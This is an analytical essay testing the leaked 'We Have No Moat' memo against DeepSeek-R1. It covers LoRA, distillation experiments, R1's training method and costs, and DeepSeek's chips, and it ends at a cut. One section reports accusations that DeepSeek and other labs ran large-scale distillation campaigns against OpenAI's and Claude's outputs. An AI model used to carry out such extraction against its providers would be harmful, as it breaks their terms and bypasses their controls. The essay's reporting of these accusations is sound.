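# Did DeepSeek-R1 prove the leaked "we have no moat" memo right?

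## What the memo predicted and why R1 was said to confirm it

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". He argued that free AI models, which anyone could improve, were overtaking the ones that Google and OpenAI kept to themselves. The memo leaked that May. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that by DeepSeek's own account matched OpenAI's o1, and several commentators said the memo had come true. But Sernau had made several separate claims, and R1 is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

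Large language models are programs that produce text, and their behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on very large amounts of text, which is usually the most expensive stage. Fine-tuning then adapts the resulting model to some purpose at much lower cost. A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, runs on its developer's computers, and customers can use it only through the developer's products or a paid interface. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Sernau and most of the press call such models "open source", which is slightly inaccurate because developers usually don't release the training data. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* that DeepSeek kept R1's training data private.

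*A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) traced Sernau's title to the investor Warren Buffett, who compared a business to a castle that needs a moat to keep competitors out. A moat can be a size advantage that lowers costs, a patent, a high cost of entry or a well-known brand. In a 1999 article, Buffett put the most weight on "the durability of that advantage". By that standard, a six-month lead is a moat only if the company can keep renewing it.

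### How the memo got out

Sernau posted the document on an internal Google system in early April, and his colleagues shared it thousands of times over the following weeks, according to a source cited in *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). An anonymous person then put it on a public Discord server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May. The last entry in the document's timeline is dated 15 April, so someone added to it after Sernau first posted it.

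People who quote the memo tend to leave out the caveats that SemiAnalysis published with it. In their introduction to the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) said that they had verified the document, that it was the opinion of one Google employee and not of the firm, and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it.

Google declined to comment on the memo's content. Two months later, Nilay Patel (2023) asked Demis Hassabis about it in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. Hassabis, who runs the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, thought the memo was real, had not read it in detail and disagreed with its conclusions. "These are just opinions," he said. He was confident because of the breakthroughs Google and DeepMind had produced over the previous decade, and he expected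 more. Sernau had made a slightly different point, that Google could not hold on to its discoveries, and this could be true even if Google kept making them.

### The argument, step by step

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody leaked the weights, and after that anyone could experiment with a capable pretrained model without paying for the pretraining.

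Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, then made LLaMA cheap to modify. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, which takes a lot of memory and expensive chips. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If B has 5,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,000 columns, the correction BA needs only 80,000 numbers, roughly 300 times fewer. The 8 is the correction's "rank". Sernau put the saving at up to several thousand times. Ten days after LLaMA leaked, a programmer named Eric Wang showed that LoRA could teach it to follow instructions within hours on a single consumer graphics card. Sernau wrote that the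 barrier to entry had fallen from the output of a whole research organisation to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop", and he put the typical price of such an update at about $100.

One LoRA update can change a model only in a limited way, but updates add up, and the rest of the memo depends on this. A hundred rank-8 updates can sum to a rank-800 update, so a long enough series of cheap updates could in principle alter the model as thoroughly as full retraining. One contributor adds dialogue, another reasoning, and another tool use, each building on the earlier work. A company that trains a giant new model from scratch discards all of this work. Willison (2023), a programmer, concluded in *Leaked Google document*, a commentary from the day of the leak, that the ability to train large models on expensive hardware was worth much less as a competitive advantage than people had thought.

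Sernau's main evidence that this was already happening was the speed of events in March and April. He reproduced a chart in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had graded several models' answers on a scale where ChatGPT stood at 100%. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version scored 68%, and three weeks later a fine-tuned descendant, Vicuna, scored 92%, one point below Google's own chatbot Bard. Sernau called the grading method "suspect" but also cited Koala, another cheap descendant, which people had compared directly with ChatGPT. He also drew a parallel with image generation, where the open model Stable Diffusion had largely displaced OpenAI's DALL-E, but admitted that nobody yet knew whether text would go the same way.

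Many small LoRA updates can change a model's weights in any direction, but it doesn't follow that they will make the model as good as a much larger one. The matrix algebra doesn't guarantee that updates from unconnected volunteers will build on each other rather than interfere. Every update also relied on a model whose pretraining Meta had paid for. Sernau had a partial answer to this second concern. He noted that the chip company Cerebras had trained open models from scratch in late March, so the community no longer depended on LLaMA, though it still depended on someone with the means to pretrain.

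### Five predictions

Sernau wrote the memo to persuade Google to publish the weights of some small models and lead the open-source community, as it had done with Chrome and Android. He therefore did not set out his forecasts as a list, but five of them are definite enough to test.

1. Technical secrets do not last. Researchers move between companies and take what they know with them, and cheap research outside the big labs erodes the value of whatever is left.
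2. Cheap iteration on small models beats training giant ones. Sernau had in mind models of under 20 billion parameters, and claimed that large models "aren't more capable in the long run" if developers can improve the small ones faster.
3. People will not pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one is of comparable quality.
4. Meta is the "one clear winner", because volunteers all over the world were building on its architecture and Meta could put their improvements straight into its products.
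5. Open-source alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changes its stance on openness.

Some of these predictions could hold while others fail. If secrets leak quickly from one rich company to another but small models never catch up with large ones, the first prediction holds and the second fails. Customers who keep paying for closed models refute the prediction about paying only if the free models are comparable. The forecast about OpenAI is the hardest of the five to prove wrong because it has no date and includes an escape clause.

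### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 was, on 20 January 2025. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The company put the weights online under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, along with six smaller models it had trained on R1's outputs.

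R1 was also cheap to use. AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, with separate rates for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes back. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. For o1, OpenAI charged $15 and $60, according to VentureBeat, or about 27 times as much.

DeepSeek's method partly resembles Sernau's recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and improved it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Like the hobbyists of 2023, DeepSeek got a striking gain by working on an existing model instead of pretraining a new one, though in its case the existing model was a large one that it had built itself.

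### Who said the memo had come true

The most quotable version came from Jackie Snow in Quartz, who wrote that DeepSeek "would prove Google prophetic". Google had prophesied nothing of the kind. One of its engineers had, and the head of its AI division had said in public that he disagreed. Snow also loosened what the engineer wrote. In the Quartz account the memo's point was that companies would never pay for AI when open-source options existed, whereas Sernau had said that people would not pay if the free option was comparable. A few lines later the claim grows again: "There might not be any moats in AI at all," perhaps not even for chipmakers, since Nvidia's shares had just collapsed. Sernau had not discussed the chip business. (Snow understated R1's price advantage, on the other hand, at seven times, by setting its output price against the $15 that OpenAI charged for input.)

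Parmy Olson's Bloomberg Opinion column of 27 January mentioned the memo more briefly. Olson wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had had no moats around their models for more than a year, because customers could easily swap one for another, and that a Google engineer had warned of this "in an infamous memo". Easy switching is a good reason to doubt that a company can keep its profits, but Sernau's reason was that volunteers with laptops would iterate faster than the giants. Olson also concluded that future winners would need both raw computing power and DeepSeek's kind of efficiency. The need for raw computing power is hard to reconcile with the memo's view that giant models are a handicap.

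Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, came closest to defending the argument itself. In *We Have No Moat*, Zemlin (2025) summarised the memo as advice to stop building the next giant model and work with the open-source community, "because they will beat us in the end", and held that events had confirmed it. He said open models used to trail closed ones by months, but the delay had shrunk to 24 hours. The evidence for the 24 hours is thin. A day after OpenAI released a research tool called Deep Research, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, put out an open imitation that Zemlin himself described as "not yet comparable". His line "There are no moats by design" is about open-source AI, which nobody can keep exclusive because its makers give it away, and does not address whether closed companies can still protect theirs.

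Others in the same discussion made similar claims without mentioning the memo. Morningstar's *DeepSeek’s R1 Launch Shows There Are No Moats Among Large Language Models* has a title that sounds like an echo of Sernau. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Goldman that OpenAI and Anthropic had momentary advantages and "haven't built durable moats".

People used the slogan to make two different claims. The strict claim is that Sernau's argument was right: cheap, open, incremental work on small models overtakes the big closed labs, with the consequences he listed. The loose claim is that no AI lab has a lasting advantage, for whatever reason. Snow began with something like the strict claim and ended with the loose one, Zemlin defended most of the strict one, and Morningstar and Moorhead asserted only the loose one. The loose claim could be true even if Sernau was wrong about nearly everything,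 for instance if a few enormous companies copied each other every three months and volunteers with laptops played no part.

### A moat and a price of entry

Part of the confusion comes from treating the cost of building a model as if it were any one company's moat. Olson's column describes a private dinner in Silicon Valley where somebody asked the chief executive of a leading AI firm whether he had a moat. He said yes, because nobody else had raised as many billions.

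The high cost of building a model can keep outsiders out of the market without protecting the companies in it from each other. Suppose that a competitive model costs a billion dollars to build and only six companies can find the money. If their models are much alike, each company has to price against the other five, and none can charge much more than its model costs to run. Hassabis came near to describing this situation in his Decoder interview, when he recalled that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had language models of roughly the same capability before ChatGPT took off. Fortune (2025) gave another instance, reporting that before R1 the accepted view was that only a handful of companies had the money and technology to compete, and that the one person who had managed to catch up was Elon Musk, by spending billions on a giant computing cluster in Memphis.

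R1 alarmed investors because it suggested that the cost of entry had dropped. A lower cost would let more companies in and make business harder for the ones already there, but it would not by itself let in Sernau's one person with a laptop. DeepSeek was a company with a wealthy hedge fund behind it and thousands of advanced chips.

Morningstar's analysts left their valuations of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet unchanged and continued to call all three "wide-moat firms". They reasoned that cheaper models would lead to more use of AI, which would bring more business to the companies that rent out the computers. Their note has "no moats" in its title, but the wide moat they credit to Alphabet, Google's parent company, is in a different business. Zemlin also expected the money to move to whoever offered the best security and ease of use. Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face told Goldman that the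 real moat was in applications.

Six months before R1, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, agreed with Sernau about secrecy in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that closed-source moats are "temporary" and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. But he added that copying takes time and money even when there is no secret to steal, citing Nvidia's chips as an example. He said DeepSeek's own moat was its team and the know-how the team had built up. He told the interviewer that money had never been the company's problem, but that American bans on advanced chips were. In a later leaked talk to investors, summarised by OODA Loop, he still named access to computing power as the main gap between China and the United States.

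## What can be copied from a stronger model by distillation

Sernau expected departing researchers to take Google's secrets with them. His timeline also contains evidence, mentioned only in passing, that knowledge can leak through a model's output. Vicuna cost $300 to train and Koala $100, according to the text that Patel and Ahmad published, and both were trained partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Their developers had this text but no access to OpenAI's weights, code or staff.

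Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). AI companies routinely do this with their own models. For example, Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes two ways to train a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next token. One method trains the student to match all of those probabilities. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 4%, the student learns both numbers. Training minimises −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every possible token v, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. This requires the teacher's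 full list of probabilities, which a company's customers usually can't get. The other method uses only the teacher's text. If the teacher wrote "Paris", training minimises −log q(Paris) and doesn't use the probability it gave "Lyon". The student learns less from each token, but anyone who can prompt the teacher can use this method.

A company that sells access to its model is therefore also selling training data to its competitors. Its terms of service can forbid them from training on the model's answers, but they already have the text. This matters for Sernau's first prediction, because a lab could keep its methods secret and still lose much of what those methods produced. How much it loses depends on how much a student model can learn from a teacher model's answers.

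### The 2023 test of cheap imitations

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) appeared the same month the memo leaked. It tested the belief that closed models would soon have no advantage, and cited SemiAnalysis's publication of the memo as an example of that belief. The eight Berkeley researchers who wrote it included all seven Koala authors, so they were testing their own approach.

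"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) tested how well smaller models could imitate ChatGPT. The researchers collected about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT dialogues, and added ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and public Discord servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on different amounts of this data. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

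The results were very different on tests with definite right answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before it was trained on ChatGPT's conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models didn't improve at coding or general knowledge either, and adding more conversations didn't help.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before this training and 81% after. The share of its answers that sounded authoritative rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers with little time or expertise tended to rate confident answers highly even when they were wrong, and GPT-4 showed the same bias when the researchers used it as a judge. This weakens the memo's argument, because Sernau's evidence that small models had nearly caught up came from GPT-4's grades for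 Vicuna and people's preferences for Koala.

Copying a narrow ability worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions. Training on these raised the larger LLaMA's score from 20 to 27, closing almost two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. Using a bigger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They concluded that companies could protect an advantage by pretraining powerful base models, but that two groups with equally good base models could easily copy each other's behaviour.

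These results are from 2023 and may not apply to later models. The student models were small and weak by later standards, and they learned mostly from ordinary chat. The researchers warned that improved data collection, or using the teacher for reinforcement learning, might work better.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 and its smaller copies

By January 2025 open-weight base models were much stronger, and R1's long solutions, including the checks and false starts, were more useful for them to imitate than chat.

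DeepSeek began with a model called R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning without any worked solutions to imitate. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program gave each attempt a reward r for a correct final answer in the required format. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then scored every attempt against the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

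Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and that of low-scoring ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

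R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek had people and its V3 model rewrite a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, fine-tuned the base model on them and ran more reinforcement learning. It then had the improved model attempt many problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, for a total of 804,745 samples. DeepSeek produced R1 by fine-tuning on these samples and running a last round of reinforcement learning.

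DeepSeek reused the roughly 800,000 samples to train the six smaller distilled models it released with R1. It fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on the samples, without reinforcement learning. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totalled about 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times as much text as the largest dataset in the Berkeley study.

This time the students improved on hard tests. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 69.7% on AIME, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was a reasoning model. That size is well within the range Sernau had in mind when he praised small models. But mathematics was the most favourable case. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o by nearly 20 points on AIME but lost to it by 16 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Students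 apparently learn to work through problems more easily than they learn scientific facts they lack, which fits the Berkeley finding about facts.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports a test of whether the teacher was necessary. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's solutions. It scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. In DeepSeek's earlier trials, reinforcement learning on general models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the cheaper and better way to improve a small model, but that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

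### What the cost of s1 leaves out

A few days after R1's release, a group led from Stanford and the University of Washington showed that a good base model might need little text from a teacher model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. This raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when they used budget forcing, which means adding the word "Wait" where the model would have stopped reasoning, so that it continues. Gemini scored 60.0%.

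The researchers graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 Gemini solutions as correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning.

| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 Gemini samples, plus budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
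| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | About 800,000 samples from R1's training | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 (671 billion parameters) | DeepSeek's full method | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small gaps mean little. But the 25-point gap between the two Qwen models that DeepSeek trained is large.

Fine-tuning s1 took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). At a rental price of a few dollars per GPU-hour, that comes to around $20, which covers only the last step of building the reasoning model. Alibaba had already paid to pretrain Qwen, and Google had paid to build Gemini. The researchers had also collected Gemini's solutions to 59,029 questions, from which they picked the final 1,000. They ran two Qwen models on the questions to discard the easy ones and used Claude to grade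 the attempts and sort the problems by topic. This selection mattered, since choosing 1,000 samples at random gave much worse results. The seven GPU-hours also exclude the training of the other models used to make that comparison.

*Continually self-improving AI*, a 2026 work that builds on s1, suggests that so few examples were enough because the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. Gudibande and colleagues took a similar view in 2023, arguing that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. If this is right, s1 copied a way of working from Gemini and got most of its mathematics from Qwen. The amount of teacher text still appears to matter. R1's 32-billion-parameter student had 800 times as many samples as s1 and beat it by 16 points on AIME, although it also had a stronger teacher.

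### Did DeepSeek distil American models?

If seven GPU-hours of copying can do this much, DeepSeek might have got R1's abilities the same way. Nine days after R1 came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). OpenAI gave no proof. Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, made the same accusation. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* cites a Bloomberg report that in late 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI accounts that they linked to DeepSeek. Given the timing, the data could have gone into V3 or R1, but nobody has shown publicly which model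 it trained, if any.

DeepSeek said in the revised R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that the base model's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books. It said some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. But DeepSeek wrote that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the final phase of pretraining.

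This denial covers only the pretraining of V3's base model. R1 also used some of V3's fine-tuning data, and the denial doesn't identify all the sources of that data. But R1-Zero skipped fine-tuning and still made most of R1's gains in mathematics. DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before o1 appeared, so it could not have been trained on o1's outputs. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. That is far below R1's score, but it shows that the method can produce reasoning without a reasoning model to copy.

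Outside observers disagreed about how much R1 relied on distillation. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but also credited R1's strong base model and reinforcement learning. Yusuf Mahmood went much further in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, saying DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack in early 2025 to create R1. He cited a DeepSeek paper that described using external data. The R1 paper supports a weaker claim, that OpenAI's answers turned up in crawled web pages. Mahmood's date is also odd, because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025.

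The 2026 accusations are mostly about models after R1. In a February memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. The alleged aim was to train R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, also describes copying that continued in the year after R1.

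Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed numbers. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese labs. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, about 1% of the total. In the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, Claude produced reasoning on a variety of tasks and graded answers. Those grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic didn't name the DeepSeek model involved or date the traffic, so the report doesn't establish whether any of these exchanges were used to train R1.

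DeepSeek's copying could have been important despite its 1% share. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 good examples to change a model's behaviour, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could be very useful. But the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much they contributed to a finished model. Anthropic competes with all three labs and used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to make the contribution sound large.

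Toner, who directs a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, accepted that Chinese companies were distilling American models and gaining from it, but thought this was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow so closely. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, similarly concludes that text from frontier models is a good way to get a model started on reasoning, but that Chinese labs would keep progressing without it. These are informed judgements, since measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, and nobody outside the labs has been able to do that.

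### What a copier still needs

This evidence seems to support Sernau's first prediction, though for a reason he gave little weight to. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but within five months DeepSeek had published a recipe for a similar model and released a set of small models trained on that model's outputs. Competitors can copy some of a model's capability by training on its answers, even if no researcher ever leaves the company that built it.

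These experiments give much less support to his prediction that open-source alternatives would eclipse OpenAI. The students came close to their teachers on AIME but stayed below them. R1's best student scored 72.6% to R1's 79.8%, and s1 scored 56.7% to Gemini's 60.0%. Reinforcement learning after distillation might take a student past its teacher, and DeepSeek expected it to add a lot, but the student's developer would then have to pay for that training as well as the copying. The developer also can't copy a stronger model until it is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

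The teacher no longer has to be a closed model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that Muennighoff's group soon replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's to make an improved version, s1.1. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert expects more developers to learn from open-weight models because the best ones are now so strong, which would make it harder to dismiss such models as copies of Claude or GPT. The American lab Thinking Machines pretrained its own model, Inkling, but began fine-tuning it on text from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

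Open teacher models make their student models less dependent on OpenAI, but somebody still has to build the teacher. R1's small students exist because DeepSeek first trained a model with 671 billion parameters, the kind of project that Sernau thought was slowing Google down. New ideas have also tended to come from the organisations with the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models as examples, all of which came from Google or OpenAI. To eclipse those companies, open developers would have to do some of that work first, at a cost of much more than $100.

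## What DeepSeek spent on chips and training

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a large general model it had already trained, so any account of R1's cost has to start with V3. Headlines in January 2025 mostly gave one figure, $6 million, which covered a single training run. Many readers took it for the whole price of catching up with OpenAI. The figure is also weak support for Sernau's second prediction, that cheap iteration on small models beats training giant ones, because the run produced a giant model.

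### Where the $6 million comes from

DeepSeek published the figure in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a month before R1 came out. It pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. That makes 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

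2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek used its own cluster, so this is a hypothetical rental cost. The number of GPU-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training costs to a model of V3's size and gets about 2.5 million, within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure.

DeepSeek also said that the total excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Patel and colleagues compared treating the $6 million as the full cost to mistaking one line of a product's parts list for the cost of the whole product. They wrote that one of V3's main innovations had taken a whole team several months. The total also excludes salaries and the training of an early R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

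DeepSeek didn't publish R1's own training cost until September 2025, when the R1 paper appeared in Nature. The company trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, spent 5,000 GPU-hours creating the fine-tuning data, and then trained R1 for about 80 hours on the same chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, *DeepSeek-R1* puts the total at $294,000.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
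| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 has to be added to V3's cost, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. V3's base model could solve enough problems to get started, while DeepSeek's earlier trials on much smaller models failed.

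So "R1 cost $6 million" is roughly right for the final training runs of V3 and R1 together, but only by luck, because in January 2025 DeepSeek hadn't disclosed how much R1 added. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company was withholding the number because it would show that DeepSeek had more chips than people thought, but the number turned out to be small. Another Chinese lab, MiniMax, reported a similar figure. It spent about 258,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $530,000, on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). DeepSeek's number leaves out its preparatory experiments, which it ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips.

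### V3 beside the memo's numbers

Sernau wrote that open-source developers were achieving with "$100 and 13B params" what Google struggled to do with "$10M and 540B". V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the 13B models and a quarter more than the 540B model. Its final training run cost more than half of Sernau's $10 million figure and over 50,000 times his $100 figure.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the weights. DeepSeek split much of V3 into many smaller networks, called "experts". For each token, a router scores every expert, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their results. A few shared experts process every token. If the router kept choosing the same experts, the others would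 learn little, so DeepSeek added an adjustable number to each score. Training lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

This design accounts for much of V3's low cost. Apertus, a Swiss open model, has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Its developers used roughly 6 million GPU-hours on comparable chips to train it on about as much text as V3, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. That is 2.2 times V3's total, for a model that uses 1.9 times as many parameters per token.

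V3 exceeds the 20 billion parameters that Sernau set as the upper limit for small models. Someone defending the memo could call it mid-sized by counting only the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token, but even that is almost twice the limit. Running V3 also requires access to all 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about 28 times the memory of the graphics card that Eric Wang used to fine-tune LLaMA.

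DeepSeek also took what Sernau had called "the hard path" and trained V3, a new giant model, from scratch. It reused the design of its earlier model, V2, but not the weights. Sernau had accepted that a new architecture can make old weights useless, and in such cases he advised using distillation to save as much of the old model's ability as possible. DeepSeek did something close to that when it used an R1-series model to improve V3.

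The part of Sernau's prediction about cheap iteration held up much better. The R1 stage took only 5% of the GPU-hours in the table, yet R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 39.2% for V3. Sernau would have expected a gain like this from a cheap second stage, but DeepSeek achieved it on a model of the size he wanted Google to stop building.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The biggest expense missing from the $5.576 million is the chips. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Early coverage of the estimate gave $1.3 billion for the servers.

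SemiAnalysis believed the fleet included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were presumably H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export restrictions. SemiAnalysis gives the details in a chip market model that it sells, so most people can't check how it got from these counts to $1.6 billion. In places, SemiAnalysis is more cautious and says it is confident only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

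The H100s are the most disputed part, because the United States never allowed their sale to China and DeepSeek could have got them only by smuggling. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with export controls. DeepSeek reports in its papers that it trained V3 and R1 on H800s and used A100s for the preparatory work on R1.

If the estimate is right, V3's final run used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips. But the whole $2.5 billion shouldn't be attributed to V3 and R1, because High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading, others were used to answer users' questions, and servers last for years. The cost of developing the two models lies between the two figures, but outsiders can't say where. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates for V3 alone ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, all far beyond a volunteer's budget.

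### Was V3 unusually cheap?

In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the week after R1's release, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei accepted the $6 million figure for V3's training run but argued that it was unsurprising.

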